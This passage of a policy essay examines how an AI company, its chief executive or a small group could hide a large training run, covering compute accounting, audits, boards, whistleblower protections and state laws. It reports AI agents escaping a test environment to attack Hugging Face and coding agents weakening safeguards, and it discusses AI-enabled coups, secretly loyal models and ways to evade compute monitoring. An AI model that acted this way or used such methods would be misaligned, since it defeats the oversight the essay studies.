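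The supplier, however, is better placed than Congress was to notice a large project. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. All three sell it computing, compete with it and own part of it, so they have reason to pay attention. They could notice that 100,000 chips had been busy day and night for a month, but this probably wouldn't surprise them, because developers rent chips to keep them busy. They also wouldn't necessarily learn what the model was for. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing leases for its own dedicated data centers, which will make it less dependent on the three companies, but its partners will still run the buildings.

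### Chips that other people want

The Manhattan Project could get more money fairly easily. If Groves remembered correctly, a committee chairman once offered him a spare billion dollars, and no other Army office had to give up anything for it. An AI company would find it much harder to get more chips at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it competes for chips with some of the world's richest technology companies, and that those it rents for short periods currently cost "significantly more" than those under its long contracts. It also needs the same chips to serve customers and do research. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Anthropic schedules its training around customers' busiest hours. A secret run would therefore usually take chip time from someone who wanted it, much as the Manhattan Project took copper and factory time from the rest of the war effort.

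If all $10 billion of Anthropic's quarterly compute spending went on chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay for about 2.3 million chips running all the time. The true number could be quite different, because the company uses several kinds of chip and pays several prices. On this estimate, the imaginary run would take about 4 percent of the chips from other users for a month. A run ten times larger would need 44 percent of them for a month, or 100,000 chips for more than nine months.

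Taking the chips from customers would be expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Less than a third went to serving customers, and most went to research. Revenue in those six months was about $16 billion, so each dollar of compute for customers brought in more than $5. At that rate, the chips for the run could have earned over $700 million if customer demand had kept them fully in use. That lost revenue would be easier to notice than the cost of the run itself, so leaders would have a strong reason to take the chips from research instead.

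Researchers might notice too. Anthropic has published estimates of how it divides its research compute, so somebody in the company can sort a week's chip use by purpose. From July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work took about 6 percent and research done by AI systems about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If two-thirds of the third quarter's compute went to research, safety work used about $30 million worth a week. The imaginary run would use about $34 million a week, so while it ran it would need more chips than all of the company's safety work, even though it would make up less than 1 percent of the company's costs.

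How noticeable the loss was would depend on which teams the chips came from. If leaders took them evenly from every research team, each would lose about 7 percent of its chip time for a month, which people could mistake for a breakdown or a late delivery. If one team lost 100,000 chips, it would want to know who had them. Developers rarely disclose how they allocate compute, as Denain and Wu note, so outsiders can't tell how closely teams guard their shares. But people who need chips to finish their work have a reason to keep track of them.

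Leaders could get around some of this by using new chips. If a company's compute spending quadruples in a year, it rises by about 40 percent a quarter. Leaders who expect several hundred thousand more chips in the spring could set aside 100,000 before any team starts using them. Researchers would get a smaller increase but wouldn't lose any chips they already had. This is the closest an AI company comes to Groves's spare billion. Only people who know the delivery schedule and can decide who gets the chips could do this, so a few engineers couldn't use it to hide a project from their bosses.

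A company could also hide the run on idle chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In an invented example of such a report, 7 percent of the compute is idle because chips are waiting as spares, out of service or newly installed. In a company with 2.3 million chips, that would be about 160,000 chips. On paper, this is more than enough for the run. In practice, a large run needs many chips that work closely together, and a spare busy with a secret run can't replace a chip that fails. A patient group could use scattered or off-peak hours. With half of the hours, the run would take 58 days.

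The log would show an owner for every job, so it would expose a careless group. A careful group might still escape notice, because Dean and Larsen think that even a strengthened audit would leave an error of about 6 percent, and the run would need only about 4 percent of the chips. They also warn that executives could lie in the published report, or a group could deceive the executives. A group could not hide a project ten times larger within that error unless it ran the project very slowly.

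### A vote on a title and a vote on a budget

The wartime Army's budget titles were broad, but it could move only limited amounts from one to another. A company's managers usually have more freedom. Directors may set limits, such as requiring a vote on any very large contract, but no Purpose Statute requires managers to spend research money on the project for which they requested it. If the chief executive moves chips from one research project to another, the research total stays the same, much as an appropriation's total did when the Army moved money within it.

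Like the House subcommittee that handled the Army's money, the directors are a small group that can ask for details the public never gets. They can also dismiss the chief executive, which no congressman could do to Stimson. But they mostly depend on what managers tell them, and a director who sees $5 billion for research compute may have no reason to ask about 3 percent of it.

Shareholders have less power over spending than Congress does. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who would control Anthropic after it sells shares to the public. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes. Ordinary shareholders can read the accounts and sell if they look bad, but even together they could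 not outvote the founders, and they do not vote on the research budget.

Investors watch profits closely, and a run is larger relative to profits. If the company had to rent extra chips for it, the $139 million would equal about 25% of Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter. Analysts would ask why costs had gone up. Managers could reply that short-term compute was expensive, which is the main reason Anthropic gave for its own loss. That answer would be true but would leave out what the compute was for, like the general reasons the War Department gave the appropriations committees.

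Lenders and business partners may ask harder questions than shareholders. The largest developers are planning data centers that cost far more than their profits, and potentially more than they can raise on their own, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus lists up to $42 billion in potential financing from the chip designer Broadcom alone. A partner with that much money at risk wants to know whether the developer can pay and whether it will use the chips. A secret training run doesn't affect either much, unless it is big enough to hurt the company's sales.

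Finance staff would be most likely to catch a payment to an unfamiliar supplier, since they know the contracts and the normal prices, as the Army's estimators did. An ordinary financial audit might also find a false invoice, but it would not normally examine what the company had computed on properly purchased chips. If the run used chips the company already had, there would be no payment to find, and the people most likely to notice would be those who allocate the chips and the researchers who asked for more and didn't get them.

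## 2023–2026: Who in an AI company would have to know, and what may it lawfully hide?

A frontier AI developer may lawfully train a model, use it for months and tell the public nothing about it. In August 2026 Anthropic used a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They ran on an internal research model that customers could not use. The public heard about the model only because the company published the proof in September.

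Outside inspection doesn't necessarily change this. That autumn, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

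Secrecy from the public is therefore no sign of wrongdoing. Legal problems arise when executives deceive their directors, investors or regulators, or when employees use the company's chips without permission.

Companies also have good business reasons to keep their best models internal. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and maybe only, inside the companies that build them, according to a report summarized in its *All Governances Papers*. A company can use such a model to automate its own research, its scarcest resource, out of sight of competitors and overseers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticizes company safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release. That approach suits cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model that is never released might never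 undergo those tests.

### A chief executive and the board

A chief executive who hid a training run from the directors would be deceiving people with more legal power than Albert Engel had in 1945. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, whose directors may inspect the books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, though they would have to suspect that something was hidden before they knew to look for it.

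OpenAI's directors had this difficulty with ChatGPT, which was much less secret. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of its release from Twitter. OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a minor research preview, so the staff may not have meant to hide it, but many employees knew about it when the board did not. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days. A board's power to dismiss an executive is therefore limited if the staff side with that executive.

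Some researchers worry about a leader who would not need the staff's support. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace them. The leader of an AI project could also build models that are secretly loyal to one person. A shorter version, *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It also warns that a few people might keep the most dangerous AI abilities to themselves.

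This argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks like weapons development and cyberattacks. One objection is that a leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. With few people left to check it, a model with its own aims could exploit the plot. That risk might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one would go ahead anyway and make matters worse for everyone else.

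Hiding a training run is much easier than staging a coup, and a chief executive could try it with today's models. The executive would need chips, a few skilled helpers and a reason for others not to ask questions. Commercial secrecy provides that reason, because employees are used to projects they may not discuss.

### A small group without the boss's permission

A few engineers would have to hide the run from the people who manage the chips and monitor their use, so the quality of a company's internal monitoring matters a good deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring turned out to be weaker than the company had thought.

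Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the attack at roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before, and found out only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. If so, the people in charge missed coordinated work by hundreds of agents, even though nobody had set out to hide it.

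A secret training run would have one advantage over those agents because it would have no victim to complain. But OpenAI has since made its systems harder to misuse. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company shut down part of its training system on July 20, restored it with more restrictions and extended its monitoring.

The same report shows that someone at OpenAI can look up which kinds of model are using the chips. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, in the reinforcement learning jobs the report analyzed, the chips assigned to Astra fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. Researchers had found other uses for most of the chips. A group with a secret project would have to disguise it as one of those other uses, and could be exposed if anyone asked the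 supposed owner about it.

### Would too many people know?

People who doubt that a company could hide a large project often argue that too many employees would have to keep quiet. The argument is a good one if the number is large. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that the secret survives the year is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each person:

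10 people: 0.99^10 ≈ 90 percent

300 people: 0.99^300 ≈ 5 percent

The 1 percent figure is invented, and people don't decide independently. Ten friends who believe in a project may keep a secret better than the formula suggests, while one resignation can set off several more. But the size of the group clearly matters.

Many people would have to know about a new frontier model, but a copy of an older one may involve very few. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. In an OpenAI video from April 2025, Altman asked the team behind it how few people could now retrain the older GPT-4 from scratch, and Alex Paino, a member of the team, guessed five to ten. His estimate was offhand, and those people would have had all of OpenAI's accumulated software and experience to draw on, but so would a secret group inside the company.

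AI agents may shrink the group further. Anthropic, for example, used them to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job other mathematicians had expected to take years. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run from August 7 to August 17. In those 11 days, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, while a single researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

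The agents' success does not show that one person could now train a frontier model in secret. In their early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform for organizing proofs. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, credits four people with building it. The agents were also following a published proof, and the proof checker Lean checked each step. A training run has no such checker, so a mistake in the data can spoil a model without producing an error message. Someone has to notice that the model is worse than it should be and work out why.

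OpenAI's figures on ordinary research tasks are a better guide to who would still be needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them from the company's November study, *The jagged frontier*. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise in these rates since March may not be due only to better agents.

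If attempts are independent, an agent with a 46 percent success rate needs a little over two attempts per task on average. The company can run the extra attempts on its chips, but somebody must recognize the failures. If nobody did, the chance of getting ten tasks in a row right would be 0.46^10, or about 1 in 2,400. One or two capable people might be enough to check the work on a small project. According to OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

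The table lists the main jobs in a hidden run. The percentages are OpenAI's estimates of unaided success, and the other entries are judgments about how the work is done.

| Job | What the person doing it would learn | Could agents do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to train and why | Everything | No. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. |
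| Assigning the chips | The size and dates of the run | Partly. Software can assign jobs, but people control the software. |
| Writing and repairing the training code | The method, and perhaps the purpose | Partly. 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. |
| Watching the run for problems | That a large run is under way | Mostly. 79 percent. |
| Writing code to run the finished model | That there is a new model | Rarely. 25 percent, though the company's existing code might do. |
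| Replacing failed chips and cables | That the chips are busy | No. Somebody has to go to the building. |

Only the first job requires full knowledge, and the person who ordered the run would do it anyway. A technician who replaces a cable is in much the same position as a pipe fitter at Oak Ridge, who didn't know what the pipes were for because the work was compartmentalized. The few people who can tell why a run is going wrong are the hardest to do without. They would see the data and the test results, so it would be difficult to mislead them for long about the model's purpose.

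Agents also reduce the number of colleagues who hear about a project by accident. OpenAI's researchers used to take technical problems to other teams, some of which held regular office hours. Attendance has fallen as agents have become better at troubleshooting, and one team has ended its office hours. A researcher on a secret project would once have had to explain some of it to someone on another team to get a bug fixed.

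But agents leave records. A company can store every instruction an agent receives and use a monitoring system to flag suspicious ones. The agent might also refuse an instruction or tell somebody about it. A chief executive could restrict who reads the records or order staff to switch the monitoring off, although that order would puzzle the people who received it. A small group would have to tamper with the records or the monitoring. Such tampering is possible. EconoTimes mentions an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI.

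People still do much of the work, though their share is falling quickly. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Several of the jobs in the table may need fewer people within a year or two.

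### What happens to someone who talks

During World War II, anyone who talked about the bomb risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. The Army could draft a suspect, and the Office of Censorship could ask editors to drop a story. An AI company can use contracts, lawyers and the power to dismiss people to protect its secrets.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after reporters published them. The episode suggests that contracts with money at stake can keep people quiet for years, but may not last once the terms become public.

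Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, but prosecutors have to show that the thief intended someone other than the owner to profit from it, which is seldom true of an employee who reports a danger. Federal law also protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. California will not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Groves could keep a physicist away from rival laboratories, but an AI company in San Francisco can only remind a departing engineer, who may be working for its main rival the next week, to say nothing.

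OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that some material might have gone to an outside safety organization. In a public statement on October 9, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

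The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

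OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help a safety investigation. Either way, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful about talking to outsiders, as the researchers said they feared. But the company could not keep the dispute private, because the three published their letter and argued their case on social media, which no scientist dismissed from Los Alamos could safely have done.

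### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that might apply to a hidden model. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and it must cover models they use only internally. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from that internal use.

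Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets twenty employees use it in secret. The law covers this model even if the company never releases it. If executives leave the model out of an assessment and tell the state that the assessment is complete, they will probably break the rule against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

At 9 × 10^25 operations, the law would not treat the same project as a frontier model. This is a serious gap because, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the models the company released in 2026 also stayed below 10^26 operations. A company could hide a model about as good as many of those it sells without having to report it to the state.

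The law also defines a catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Perhaps no one would think that a model that quietly favored the company's chief executive carried such a risk. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but training a model in secret does not count as one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

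SB 53 may do more by protecting employees. A company may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns, and their regular summaries to the board must not reveal a complaint about a director or officer to that person. These rules could help an engineer who discovers a chief executive's secret project. However, the protection doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR, and a data center technician would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

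New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's law. It will require companies of the same size to publish a safety framework, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, the state has already opened registration for large developers, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Until then, a regulator mostly has to trust what a company reports about models that nobody outside has seen. An auditor could check those reports against the company's own records. The auditor would have a fair chance of noticing a large hidden run if the records included every job on the chips, but would probably find nothing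 if given only the safety paperwork.

A state can also act under older and broader laws. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns experimental models, and its caption cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the further accusation that OpenAI stonewalled state investigators. No court has tested these claims yet. The suit shows that an attorney general can sue over unreleased models, although California's had a public attack to start from.

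### Borrowing secrecy from a government

Federal securities law requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Anthropic now has this duty because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company with this duty, acting alone, may lawfully include an undisclosed training run in a broad total for research, but it may not record payments to an invented weather station, as the imaginary navy did.

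The government can lift that restriction. When Congress added the duty to keep accurate books to the Securities Exchange Act in 1977, it also added Section 13(b)(3), which exempts a person who cooperates with a federal agency on a matter of national security. The head of the agency must issue a specific written directive that sets out the facts, under the President's authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it. In 2006 President Bush allowed the Director of National Intelligence to authorize such directives.

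Howard Hughes could lend the CIA his name because he had no outside shareholders to answer to. With a directive, a company with outside shareholders could keep misleading records of a secret project without breaking the accounting rules. The exemption covers only those rules, so it does not give executives general permission to lie to investors. An agency that issues directives must keep them all on file and send a summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees each October.

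Companies that do secret work usually don't need to falsify their accounts. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin announced a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft program, after smaller losses on it in 2024. When a contractor expects a fixed-price contract to cost more than it will bring in, accounting rules require it to record the whole expected loss at once. The loss was about 5 percent of the quarter's $18.2 billion in sales, too large to leave unexplained, and it helped cut the quarter's profit to $342 million from about $1.6 billion a year earlier. Lockheed blamed problems with design, integration and testing, but would not say what it was building. Investors sold the shares heavily that day, knowing how much the program had lost but not what it was for, like readers of the Pentagon's code names in the 1980s.

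An AI company could report a classified training project in the same way. It would have a lawful reason to refuse to explain the project, even to some of its own directors. Federal rules let a contractor's board formally exclude members without a security clearance from classified work, though the chairman generally must have one. An employee who leaked would risk prison as well as dismissal. A chief executive could get these legal protections for secrecy only with the government's agreement, and a small group hiding from its bosses could hardly get them at all.

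Some proposals would involve the government on a much larger scale. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted the leading AI, cloud and data center companies to get long-term contracts. It also wanted what they needed to have a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for suppliers. The Manhattan Project had gone without a top rating for most of its orders to avoid attracting attention, so the commission was evidently thinking more of the project's speed and money than of its secrecy.

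Even so, such a program would probably work largely in secret. Its supporters can argue that clearances and guarded buildings would make it harder for a foreign state to steal a model or plant people on the staff. The program would also have overseers that a private company lacks. Congress would approve the money, and if the Pentagon ran the program under special access rules, the defense committees, or at least eight of their members, would get a yearly account of its costs.

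Those overseers would see what the whole program cost, but not what each training run was for. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and they would also be working together under rules that punish people for asking about work outside their own. Program managers at the National Reconnaissance Office hid billions of dollars from their own director under similar rules. An official in a government AI project could hide a training run just as well, at least until someone with the right clearance compared the list of approved runs with the record of what the chips had run.
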